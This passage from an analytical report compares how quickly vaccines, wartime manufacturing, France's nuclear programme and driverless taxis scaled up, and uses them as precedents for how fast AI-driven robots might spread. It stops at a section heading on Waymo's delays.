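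But familiarity is only a small part of the complementary investment that such a machine needs. Consider a building firm with two office workers and eighteen people on site, all working the same hours. If AI halves the time needed for office work, the firm saves 5% of its total hours and counts as an adopter in every survey. Before it could save time on site, manufacturers would have to build suitable machines in large numbers. The firm would then have to buy or hire them, make them safe around people and change the order of the work.

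The time generative AI took to reach 60% of working-age Americans is therefore a poor guide to how quickly construction robots will spread. Online retail is a closer precedent, because it combined a cheap digital service with buildings, vehicles and labour. Eighteen years after half of American households went online, nearly nine-tenths of retail spending still took place offline. Shoppers had to change their habits and retailers had to build warehouses during those years, so machines that people urgently want could spread faster.

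## Vaccine timelines, from the laboratory to mass vaccination

Vaccines show how fast a physical technology can spread when people want it urgently. A new vaccine usually goes through years of human trials before public release. In 2020, however, several companies went from a virus's genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine in under a year. Within another year, 55% of the world's people had received a dose (Medical Xpress, 2021), but only 7% of people in low-income countries had (KFF, *A Year of Vaccine Inequity*, 2021).

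The path from laboratory to mass vaccination has seven steps. Researchers identify the microbe that causes a disease, make a candidate vaccine and test it in people. A regulator then licenses the vaccine, and manufacturers produce it in quantity. Finally, each country introduces the vaccine and raises its coverage, the share of the target population that has been vaccinated. AI that designs vaccines directly shortens only the second step, so its effect on the total time depends on how long the other six take.

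### From the cause of a disease to a vaccine

The dates below come from *COVID-19 Vaccine Development and Rollout in Historical Perspective* (Glassman, Kenny and Yang, 2022). Other sources differ by a few years for some diseases.

| Disease | Microbe identified | First vaccine | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 1908 | 1955 | 47 |
| Mumps | 1935 | 1967 | 32 |
| Measles | 1954 | 1963 | 9 |
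| Hepatitis B | 1965 | 1981 | 16 |
| Ebola | 1976 | 2019 | 43 |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 1981 | 2006 | 25 |
| HIV | 1983 | None | – |
| COVID-19 | 2020 | 2020 | Under 1 |

Glassman and colleagues found an average gap of 48 years across all the vaccines in their data except those for smallpox and COVID-19. That average is a poor base rate for a new vaccine. Rethink Priorities' *Analyzing the timeline of vaccine research* points out that scientists identified many microbes long before the technology existed to make vaccines against them. Polio researchers, for instance, could not grow the virus outside nerve tissue until 1949, and they had a vaccine six years later.

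The mumps vaccine shows how much the measured development time depends on the start date. The microbiologist Maurice Hilleman took a sample of the virus from his daughter's throat in 1963, and his vaccine was licensed four years later, the modern record until 2020. Most vaccines after the Second World War took 10 to 15 years from conception to licence.

Mao, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines*, found similar times for eight vaccines against other diseases. The median time from idea to first approval was 14.2 years, compared with 0.9 years for ten COVID-19 vaccines. Times for the eight ranged from 4 to 34 years, and the researchers picked them to illustrate different kinds of vaccine, so the median is only a rough guide.

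### The COVID-19 calendar

Moderna's vaccine has the most detailed public timeline. It uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The injected mRNA causes some of the patient's cells to make the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to attack. Designing the vaccine therefore meant choosing a genetic sequence. The design and shipping dates below come from a Moderna press release, and most of the others come from testimony by Moderna's president, Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*.

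| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 44 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose (phase 1) | 65 |
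| 18 May | Moderna reports antibodies in the first eight volunteers | 128 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins, with 600 volunteers | 139 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins, with 30,000 volunteers | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna reports 94% efficacy | 324 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use | 342 |
| 31 December | Moderna has delivered 17.8 million doses to the US government | 355 |

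Human trials took 259 of the 342 days between the release of the virus's genetic sequence and the vaccine's authorisation. Moderna designed the vaccine in two days, but only because of earlier work. It had been developing coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and already knew that the spike protein was a good target. It had also made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the previous two years, and had raised over $5 billion in a decade. Its first authorised vaccine came ten years after the company was founded in 2010.

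### Waits removed and waits that remained

Companies saved most of their time by removing pauses between steps. In 2020, one company cut its review of phase 2 results before starting phase 3 from the usual six months to three weeks, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report on the federal vaccine programme by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on safety data from earlier vaccines of the same type. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The US government bore much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

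Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* estimates the savings by comparing Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine with other products:

- **Recruitment.** Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 volunteers in under 16 weeks, whereas a trial of an mRNA rabies vaccine that began in 2013 had needed 813 days to enrol 101.
- **Infections.** Pfizer's trial had its first efficacy results after 105 days. Trials of the HPV vaccine took 529.
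- **Review.** The FDA authorised the vaccine 21 days after Pfizer applied. A standard review takes about ten months.

The three savings add up to nearly four years by this estimate. That total is probably too high. The first two savings overlap because early volunteers can catch the disease while a trial is still recruiting others.

The saving on infections came from the pandemic itself. A trial can measure efficacy only after enough volunteers who received a placebo have fallen ill:

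cases = volunteers on placebo × monthly infection rate × months

With 15,000 people on placebo and an infection rate of 1% a month, a trial records 150 cases in one month. At 0.1% a month, reaching 150 cases takes ten months or ten times as many volunteers. Trials therefore take longer when a disease is spreading slowly, however good the vaccine is.

Some waits remained. All six companies in the federal programme collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial. Moderna's two doses had to be 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of follow-up after the second, less than the six months or more that an application for a full licence typically includes.

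### Making the doses

Regulators had authorised 32 COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2021, but *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) shows that 27 of them had little effect on the course of the pandemic. The other five came from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and BioNTech, Sinovac, Moderna and Sinopharm, which could all manufacture at very large scale. Pfizer and AstraZeneca each produced about 3 billion doses by the end of 2021, and Moderna shipped 807 million that year.

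Pfizer had no time to design larger equipment for wrapping mRNA in protective fat, so it ran many small mixers side by side. Novavax had a candidate by April 2020 and reported 90% efficacy in June 2021. But it had sold its only factory in 2019, and the plants it hired produced vaccine of varying purity. European regulators authorised the vaccine only in December 2021, and American regulators in mid-2022. Contamination at a contractor's plant in Maryland ruined 75 million doses of Janssen's vaccine and stopped production for months.

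Even the successful companies ran short of materials and skilled staff. GAO reports that one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had previously been ready to ship within a week. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply to the United States by the end of March. Hoge told Congress that filling vials had become one of Moderna's bottlenecks, so the company was seeking permission to put up to 15 doses in each vial.

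### Who received them

The world went from giving about 1 million vaccine doses a day in early January 2021 to more than 40 million by the end of June, according to Glassman and colleagues. Most of the early doses went to rich countries. In September 2021, 60% of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with just over 3% in low-income countries (UN News, *UN analysis shows link between lack of vaccine equity and widening poverty gap*, 2022). At the end of the year, the shares were 71% in developed countries, 65% in most developing countries and 20% in the least developed countries (UN DESA, *COVID-19 vaccination in LDCs*, 2021). The 20% is higher than KFF's 7% partly because the United Nations' list of least developed countries includes some, such as Bangladesh, that are not classed as low-income.

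Supply was the main constraint on vaccination in poor countries for most of 2021, because rich countries had bought early and countries with vaccine factories restricted exports. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of the year but delivered 767 million. Supply stopped being the biggest constraint in Africa early in 2022, according to the ONE Campaign, yet by August 2024 only 39% of people there had received a dose. By then the obstacles were more likely to be delivery and demand, since many people no longer saw the disease as an urgent threat.

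### Smallpox and polio

Smallpox vaccination is an extreme case of slow delivery. According to *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era*, Edward Jenner made his first attempt at a vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, 184 years later. Some places made rapid progress. Glassman and colleagues write that Copenhagen reported no smallpox deaths in the ten years after Denmark made vaccination compulsory in 1810. But vaccine material did not reach Japan until 1849, or Mozambique until the end of the century. It was hard to keep fresh on long journeys, so a Spanish expedition of 1803 preserved it by infecting orphan children with cowpox, two at a time, during the voyage.

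Vaccinating everyone against smallpox was still too difficult for many countries in the 1960s. India tried to do it in three years but raised coverage only from about 60% to 68%. Health workers succeeded after they switched to looking for new cases and vaccinating the people around each one, so eradication didn't require near-universal coverage.

Polio vaccination in the United States was one of the fastest rollouts before COVID-19. The vaccine was licensed in April 1955, and by August health workers had given 4 million doses, enough for about 10% of children under 12. They did so without a federal distribution plan, and despite faulty batches containing live virus that killed 11 people and paralysed hundreds. By 1961, 54% of all Americans had received three doses. Cuba was faster still. In 1962, it reached 88% of children aged 14 and under within a year.

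The polio vaccine spread slowly where there were few clinics to deliver it. In 1974, fewer than 5% of infants in developing countries received three doses in their first year of life. Global vaccine coverage took an average of 36 years to reach 20% and 42 years to reach 40%, counting only the vaccines that have reached each level. COVID-19 vaccines reached those levels in about 8 and 11 months. The figures for older vaccines probably overstate the delay, because Glassman and colleagues counted missing records as zero. In nearly two thirds of cases, a country's first recorded coverage was already 40% or more.

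### Why poor countries wait

*Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) measured how long countries took to start using four vaccines and three malaria products after regulators first approved them. Five years after approval, no low-income country had introduced any of the vaccines, and after ten years an average of only 4% had.

The hepatitis B vaccine took 13 years to reach the average high-income country and 21 years to reach the average low-income country. The vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia, took 9 and 19 years. Both vaccines took longer to reach the average low-income country than the 14 years a vaccine typically takes to develop.

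The malaria products spread faster, reaching an average of 37% of low-income countries after ten years. New combination drugs reached 70%, probably because malaria was becoming resistant to the old ones. Countries were about twice as likely to start using a product in a given year once WHO had first recommended it, but a later, broader recommendation was associated with slower adoption. There is no obvious reason why broader advice would have slowed countries down, so neither result is strong evidence of cause and effect.

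Gavi, an international alliance founded in 2000, helps poor countries pay for vaccines. *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries* (Luthra, Jin and colleagues, 2021) tracked 38 vaccines against six diseases in 69 of these countries, using records up to 2017. The median time from a vaccine's first licence anywhere to its first introduction in a Gavi-supported country was 5.4 years, with a range of 0.6 to 10.8. Most of the 69 countries waited longer, because this figure covers only the time until the first of them introduced the vaccine. A five-in-one vaccine that includes Hib took 20.5 years from its first licence to reach its target coverage across the 69 countries.

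Most of that time passed before countries began vaccinating. After Gavi opened applications for a vaccine, the median country took 2.2 years to apply and another 1.6 years to start vaccinating. It then needed only 1.4 years to reach the target, which Luthra and colleagues set at roughly the country's existing coverage for the standard diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. Clinics that already vaccinated infants could easily add another injection. HPV vaccine was slower to arrive because it is for adolescents, and most countries had no system for vaccinating them. The fastest case, at 0.6 years, was a meningitis vaccine for Africa that WHO's advisers had recommended before it was licensed.

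Money is only part of the explanation. *Status of New Vaccine Introduction* (Kaur, Casey and colleagues, 2023) reports that 49% of high-income countries had not introduced rotavirus vaccine by 2021, compared with 25% of low-income ones. Rotavirus kills few children in rich countries, so their governments have less reason to hurry. The paper also reports that the pandemic disrupted other vaccine programmes, and new introductions fell from 48 in 2019 to 15 in 2020.

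A vaccine approved in one country can also wait months for approval in another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Global disparities in regulatory approval of prophylactic vaccines, 2005–2024*, collected the approval dates of 416 vaccines. The median delay between a vaccine's first approval anywhere and a later approval in another country was 213 days, or 299 without COVID-19 vaccines. The median was 213 days in high-income countries and 471 in low-income ones, though the low-income figure is based on only nine approvals.

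These delays cover only the approvals that took place. Two thirds of the vaccines were approved in only one country, and the African region recorded 56 approvals in twenty years, compared with 2,410 in Europe. A delay also includes any time before the manufacturer applied, so it can be long even where the regulator works quickly.

### What faster design would have saved

If AI had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days out of 342, or 0.6%. For HIV, which still has no vaccine more than forty years after researchers identified the virus, a working design could save decades. Design and early testing also take a long time for ordinary products. *Development, launch, and scale-up of health products in low-income and middle-income countries* covers 59 vaccines, drugs and other health products. Their median time from idea to proof of concept was 6.9 years, and regulatory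 approval took another 2.2. AI design therefore helps most where the science is unsolved, and COVID-19 was an unusually easy case.

AI could also speed up trials, manufacturing and review. The table applies these speedups to Moderna's calendar, using generous assumptions. Early trials shrink to six weeks, enough for two doses 28 days apart and two weeks for antibodies to develop. The final trial enrolls all its participants on the first day, but still needs 28 days between doses and 60 days of follow-up.

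| Change, added to those above it | Days saved | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Instant design | 2 | 340 |
| First batch ready to inject at once | 63 | 277 |
| Instant review by the FDA | 18 | 259 |
| Early trials cut to six weeks | 91 | 168 |
| Instant recruitment for the final trial | 38 | 130 |

In this scenario the FDA authorises the vaccine around 20 May 2020, seven months earlier than it did. The remaining 130 days are spent waiting for volunteers' bodies to respond, and the final trial also needs enough infections in that time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. For a two-dose vaccine to meet that goal, regulators would probably have to accept shorter follow-up or rely more on data from similar vaccines.

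There is little direct evidence that AI saves this much time. Mao and colleagues suggest that it could analyse past trial data and run simulations to supplement trials, but they don't measure any time saved. The recent studies of approval and manufacturing provide only indirect evidence. After adjusting for other differences, Wang and colleagues found that vaccines with an accelerated first approval reached other countries about a year sooner than the rest. However, regulators move faster on vaccines that many countries urgently want, so the review process may explain only part of that year.

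In 2020, regulators and companies used money, extra staff and priority treatment to cut most of the waiting in vaccine development, and they did so without today's AI. AI might make some of those time savings practical in ordinary times, when a standard FDA review takes ten months rather than three weeks. But the vaccine developer Stanley Plotkin, quoted in Quartz's *Has Covid-19 permanently altered the development timetable for other vaccines?* (2021), expected later vaccines to take at least four or five years. Without an emergency, developers can take longer to learn about a vaccine's long-term effects before a mass campaign begins.

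Manufacturing has more room for improvement, but software alone can't provide it. The team behind the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine saved time on its first batch in 2020 partly by replacing slow laboratory cultures with molecular tests. According to *Critical Path to First-in-Human Batches of ChAdOx Vectors, Including for Emergency Response* (2026), the team was also lucky that its facility had just been making a similar product, and losing any one of a few experienced people could have stopped the work. AI could plausibly make such a team less dependent on individual experts.

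The billionth dose of that vaccine came 566 days after the virus's sequence was published. *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine* cites a model in which an improved process could have produced a billion doses before the end of May 2020. The model assumes that factories, trained staff and materials were already on standby. Moderna had none of these on standby, and agreed to work with its main manufacturing partner, Lonza, only in May 2020. Even if the FDA had authorised Moderna's vaccine that month, most people would still have had to wait for factories to produce it.

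## Production surges in war and under state programmes

A robot that could do most manual work would be in huge demand while few factories were able to make it, as happens with a newly authorised vaccine. Wars and state programmes provide the best evidence of how fast manufacturers can expand in such conditions. American factories made 16 times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940. France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from about 8% to 75% in 17 years. Other equally urgent programmes failed.

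### Growth before and after a demand shock

Epoch AI compared how fast the output of six goods grew before and after a sudden jump in demand. The growth figures below are yearly multipliers, meaning one year's output divided by the previous year's. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Speed-up (after ÷ before) | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
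| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

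A multiplier m converts to a doubling time as follows:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln(2) / ln(m)

For fighter planes, the doubling time after the shock was 12 × 0.693 / 1.030, or about 8 months. Before the shock, with a multiplier of 1.25, it was 37 months.

Epoch AI concludes that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the largest speed-up in the table, for rubber, and the smallest, for drones. In one of its scenarios, manufacturers are making 200,000 humanoid robots a year when a shock arrives at the end of 2027. If growth then speeds up as much as it did in the historical cases, output reaches 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

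Output would have to grow 3.7-fold to 5.3-fold a year for three years to reach those numbers. In the table, only American tanks and synthetic rubber grew that fast. The rates are this high because the scenario applies a wartime speed-up to a product whose output is already doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's own estimates are lower once it allows for the time needed to build factories and make parts.

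### Drones and shells since 2022

Pilots steer FPV (first-person-view) drones through an onboard camera. Epoch AI reports that makers of these drones started in small workshops and reached more than 2 million a year. A multiplier of 1.32 a year seems too low for that growth, since it would raise output only 2.3-fold in three years. The figure probably describes drones of every kind, because Epoch AI's trend for all drones is almost the same, at 1.29 a year. If so, the table greatly understates how fast military drone production grew. Workshops could expand quickly because they could assemble small drones from bought parts without a purpose-built factory.

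Production of artillery shells grew faster than drone production in the table but more slowly than production of most of the wartime goods, even though the shells' design was decades old. The US Army was receiving about 14,000 large shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine. It aimed for 100,000 a month by late 2025 but had reached only about 40,000. Neither the United States nor the European Union had ordered civilian factories to switch to munitions, which the US government had done in 1942.

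### American aircraft and the car industry

In the late 1930s skilled mechanics at American manufacturers built each plane largely by hand, and an order for fifty counted as large, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In 1944 the industry built more than 96,000 military planes, sixteen times as many as four years earlier, so output had doubled every year on average. The planes also got bigger, so their total weight rose 45-fold, doubling about every nine months.

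This expansion began well before the United States entered the war in December 1941. Britain and France had been ordering American planes since 1938, and *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the history, suggests that their money brought the peak forward by as much as a year. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller factories rose from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

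The government's own orders stalled in 1940 over who would bear the risk. In June Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. They feared that the emergency would be short and leave them with unwanted factories, and they could deduct the cost of those factories from their taxable income only over 16 to 20 years. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off new factories over five years. The government eventually paid almost 90% of the cost of expansion and conversion.

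Car companies and their suppliers knew more about mass production than aircraft makers did, but many were slow to join in. As long as civilians were buying cars, aircraft firms had trouble finding subcontractors among the car industry's suppliers. After Pearl Harbor, the government cut civilian production so drastically that smaller firms had no other work.

Ford made the most ambitious attempt to build planes like cars, at Willow Run in Michigan. Parts of the plant began production in September 1941, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* dates B-24 bomber production there from May 1942. Ford set up a complete assembly line from the start, but it began production later than most other aircraft makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. A bomber was much more complex than a car, and its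 design kept changing. The museum's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944* says the plant produced a bomber every 63 minutes at its peak. Ford made 8,685 B-24s, almost half the total, including 1,893 kits that it sent elsewhere for assembly.

William Knudsen, the car executive who directed war production, expected tooling to take 18 months and the climb to peak output another 18, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Aircraft production as a whole took a little longer. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, and production peaked in 1944.

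Manufacturers had asked the government to freeze its designs, but crews in the desert needed different equipment from crews in the Arctic. The air force let factories build standard models and had other workers adapt them afterwards. During the war it opened 28 modification centres, which at their peak employed more than 45,000 people to add guns, armour and radio equipment. This allowed mass production to go ahead without a fully settled design, but it was expensive.

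Experience made the factories much more efficient. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of work for each B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. A shortage of managers was harder to overcome, since the five leading aircraft companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943. AI might ease that shortage in a future expansion.

### Synthetic rubber

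Aircraft firms had an existing industry to expand, but for synthetic rubber the United States had little more than laboratory chemistry and some small plants. According to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026), Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled the plantations that had supplied 97% of America's natural rubber. The US rubber stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 tons, less than the country had used in 1941.

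The main substitute, GR-S, combined three parts butadiene with one part styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so the government had no existing supply to divert and had to pay for an industry to make it. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Field (2025), an earlier version of the paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | Standard Oil of New Jersey begins talks with military planners about synthetic rubber |
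| November 1940 | Government advisers propose a programme of 100,000 tons a year |
| February 1941 | Jesse Jones, who controls federal lending, cancels it as a waste of money |
| May 1941 | Jones agrees to 40,000 tons a year under pressure from Knudsen |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and no butadiene plant is under construction |
| January to April 1942 | The target rises from 400,000 to 800,000 tons a year |
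| September 1942 | A presidential committee calls for a single administrator and no more changes of process |
| February 1943 | The first large butadiene plant starts up |

GR-S output was under 4,000 tons in 1942, 182,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 756,000 in 1945, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. It grew 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and 13% in 1945, which is much less even than a single multiplier of 4.65 suggests.

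Epoch AI says the US synthetic rubber industry took four years to build. Wilson (1945), in *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs*, counted two years from the loss of Singapore. Counting from Standard Oil's first talks gives about five. Much of the difference is time officials spent deciding whether the country needed the plants. Construction could be very quick after that. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 men worked 12-hour days, seven days a week, and had three rubber-making units running within seven months, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

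The choice of process also affected the speed. Standard Oil wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, which would be cheaper in the long run but required untested methods and complicated plants. Making it from alcohol required simpler plants, and the country already had distilleries. In January 1942 the government ordered whiskey makers to switch 60% of their capacity to industrial alcohol. The three large alcohol-based plants opened in 1943 and exceeded their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum-based plants opened only in 1944. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied three quarters of the butadiene produced.

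Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) had warned in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* that delays of only 120 days could cut the expected output for 1943 to less than half, and GR-S production did fall short by more than half. To make existing tyres last, the government imposed a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and rationed petrol nationwide, although the country had plenty of petrol.

Wilson, reporting on a programme he ran, wrote that "no military operation was delayed because rubber equipment was lacking". Field disagrees, and argues that the shortage helped to rule out an invasion of France in 1943. But Field's argument relies on the rough assumption that the invasion accounted for the whole rise in rubber use between 1943 and 1944, and landing craft were also scarce.

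Field calculates that the programme's 51 plants cost about $2.2 billion to build and run, whereas buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million.

### France's reactors

France's nuclear programme shows that a government can sustain rapid construction in peacetime. After oil prices rose fourfold in 1973, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large programme of nuclear power stations in March 1974. It called for 44 plants to be under construction by 1980, according to Energy Transition's *French nuclear power history* (2015). In *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans*, the state-owned utility EDF counts 56 reactors built between 1974 and 1989, or nearly four a year.

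Nuclear power supplied roughly 8% of French electricity in 1973, 24% in 1980, 65% in 1985 and 75% in 1990. Its growth duration, measured against a ceiling of 75%, was about 13 years, compared with the median of 37 years that Greene and colleagues found for complex technologies. The share is still about 70%, from 57 reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*.

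France could start quickly because it bought a proven design. Forty of the 44 planned plants were to use designs licensed from the American company Westinghouse, and EDF built them in series with few differences between reactors. Britain chose its own gas-cooled design. Construction of the first large station of that type, Dungeness B, started in 1965, but it produced no electricity until 1983.

EDF also kept building when demand fell short of forecasts. In 1973, French planners forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, about 75% more than it did. Global Chance, a French group critical of the programme, points out that the error was plain by the end of the 1970s, yet construction continued at a pace that matched the forecast. American utilities faced a similar slowdown in demand and cancelled more than a hundred reactors. The American industry was split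 among dozens of companies, which had ordered many different designs and had to raise money from private investors. Regulators also changed safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Opposition was less of an obstacle in France than in West Germany, where protests and court cases delayed several plants. Energy Transition notes that the French government did not consult the public.

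France did not sustain this pace. In 2007, after years without starting any reactors, EDF began building one of a new design at Flamanville. It did not connect the reactor to the grid until December 2024.

### What the fast programmes had in common

All these programmes had a buyer that wanted the product badly enough to accept losses. Private firms would not have made GR-S on their own, because natural rubber was cheap in normal times. Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* concludes that companies needed guaranteed prices and sales. It also finds that the German firm I.G. Farben, which worked for fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than American firms whose costs the government covered. Covering every cost gets plants built quickly but gives their owners less reason to economise. Governments that paid for COVID-19 vaccine factories before the trial results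 came in similarly risked wasting money to start production sooner.

Builders also kept to designs they knew or postponed changes. France kept to Westinghouse's reactor design, and the air force left changes to its modification centres. The rubber programme fell behind where it relied on untested petroleum processes.

Existing plants helped in two of the three cases. Car factories and distilleries already had buildings, machinery and trained workers, though at Willow Run experience with cars did not transfer easily to bombers. French reactor builders had to start from bare ground at many sites, and their programme took longer than either wartime one.

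Governments also suspended ordinary rules. The US government stopped firms from serving civilian customers and limited driving speeds, while the French government avoided a public debate about nuclear reactors.

Humanoid robot production would meet only some of these conditions. Todd suggests in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that car plants could again provide buildings and workers. But manufacturers have not settled on a design, and the buyers would be thousands of separate firms. Planning, safety and competition rules would also stay in force unless a government treated robots as an emergency.

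### Failures under the same pressure

People remember these programmes because they worked, so a list of them exaggerates what urgency can achieve. The rubber crisis is a fairer test because the same government tried several solutions at once. In 1942 Congress voted $45 million for a programme based largely on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. The plants needed four years to mature, and farmers ploughed up most of them before they yielded much. Officials also expected 60,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944, but received 26,000 and 33,000. Neither effort came close to its goal, even with public money and a determined buyer.

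American mobilisation in the First World War is another counterexample. It took too long, according to the Warfare History Network, and Roosevelt had that failure in mind when he began rearming. The slow growth in shell production since 2022 suggests that governments still find it hard to raise production as fast as they did in the 1940s.

Epoch AI's table also leaves out most of the delay before plants opened, because it compares growth rates before and after a shock. A forecast that applies wartime growth from the day a capable robot appears would therefore be too fast, even if the growth rate were right.

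Robot production could expand faster than this, because demand for capable robots could exceed demand for anything in the table. Billions of people do physical work, and the market for a machine that did it for much less would be far larger than the wartime market for tanks. Demand would also last. Aircraft makers held out for better terms in 1940 because they expected orders to collapse when the emergency ended. A robot maker with decades of sales ahead would have less reason to fear such a collapse, and private investors might put up money that only governments would risk in the 1940s.

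That argument is strongest where money is the constraint and weaker where the delay is physical or technical. More demand could not have made guayule grow faster or an untested butadiene process work the first time. The argument also assumes that the robots are already good. Todd expects early models to be unreliable, which would hold demand down, and thinks some buyers will insist on better-than-human performance. If robots improved gradually, manufacturers would have time to prepare, but there would be no sudden shock like Pearl Harbor.

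The surges show that makers of complex goods can at least double their output every year for several years. They are weaker support for Binder's forecast that an entire industrial economy could do the same. Aircraft factories took workers, materials and suppliers from the rest of the economy, and American car companies almost stopped making civilian cars. Field finds that productivity across American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1945, mainly because so many factories had switched to products they had little experience of making.

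## Counts of AI-driven machines in service

Driverless taxis now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities, 21 years after robot cars first finished a desert race. Factories use about five million robots, but most repeat fixed movements, and humanoid robots are still rare outside laboratories and trials. Companies building AI-driven machines have had to make them reliable, get permission to use them and find paying customers, whereas wartime aircraft makers already had working planes and a government that wanted every one they built.

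### Driverless cars since 2004

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. Google started a driverless-car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009.

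| Date | Event | Years since the 2005 race |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish a DARPA race among other cars on a closed air base | 2 |
| October 2015 | Google's car carries a blind man alone on public roads in Austin, Texas | 10 |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a paid driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona | 15 |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour | 18 |
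| August 2024 | Waymo reaches 100,000 paid rides a week | 19 |
| April 2025 | Waymo reaches 250,000 paid rides a week | 19.5 |
| October 2026 | Waymo serves 15 American cities | 21 |

The number of cities comes from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026), which also reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before.

The most detailed recent figures are for California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from them that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026. That was 50% more than a year earlier, a doubling time of about 20 months. Waymo's national ride count grew faster between August 2024 and April 2025, with a doubling time of about six months.

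Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Including other cities, the total is at least 3,600. On these figures, a car in California averages about 24 rides a day. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the whole fleet would give about 610,000 rides a week. Herger asks in the title whether the true figure is 4 million a month, or about 920,000 a week, which would require a larger fleet or busier cars.

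Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver by October 2026 (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026) and were adding 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). At that rate, they account for only about one in 16,000 of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Other countries also have driverless taxis, and the Chinese company Baidu reported a peak of 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

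### Why fifteen years passed before the first public service

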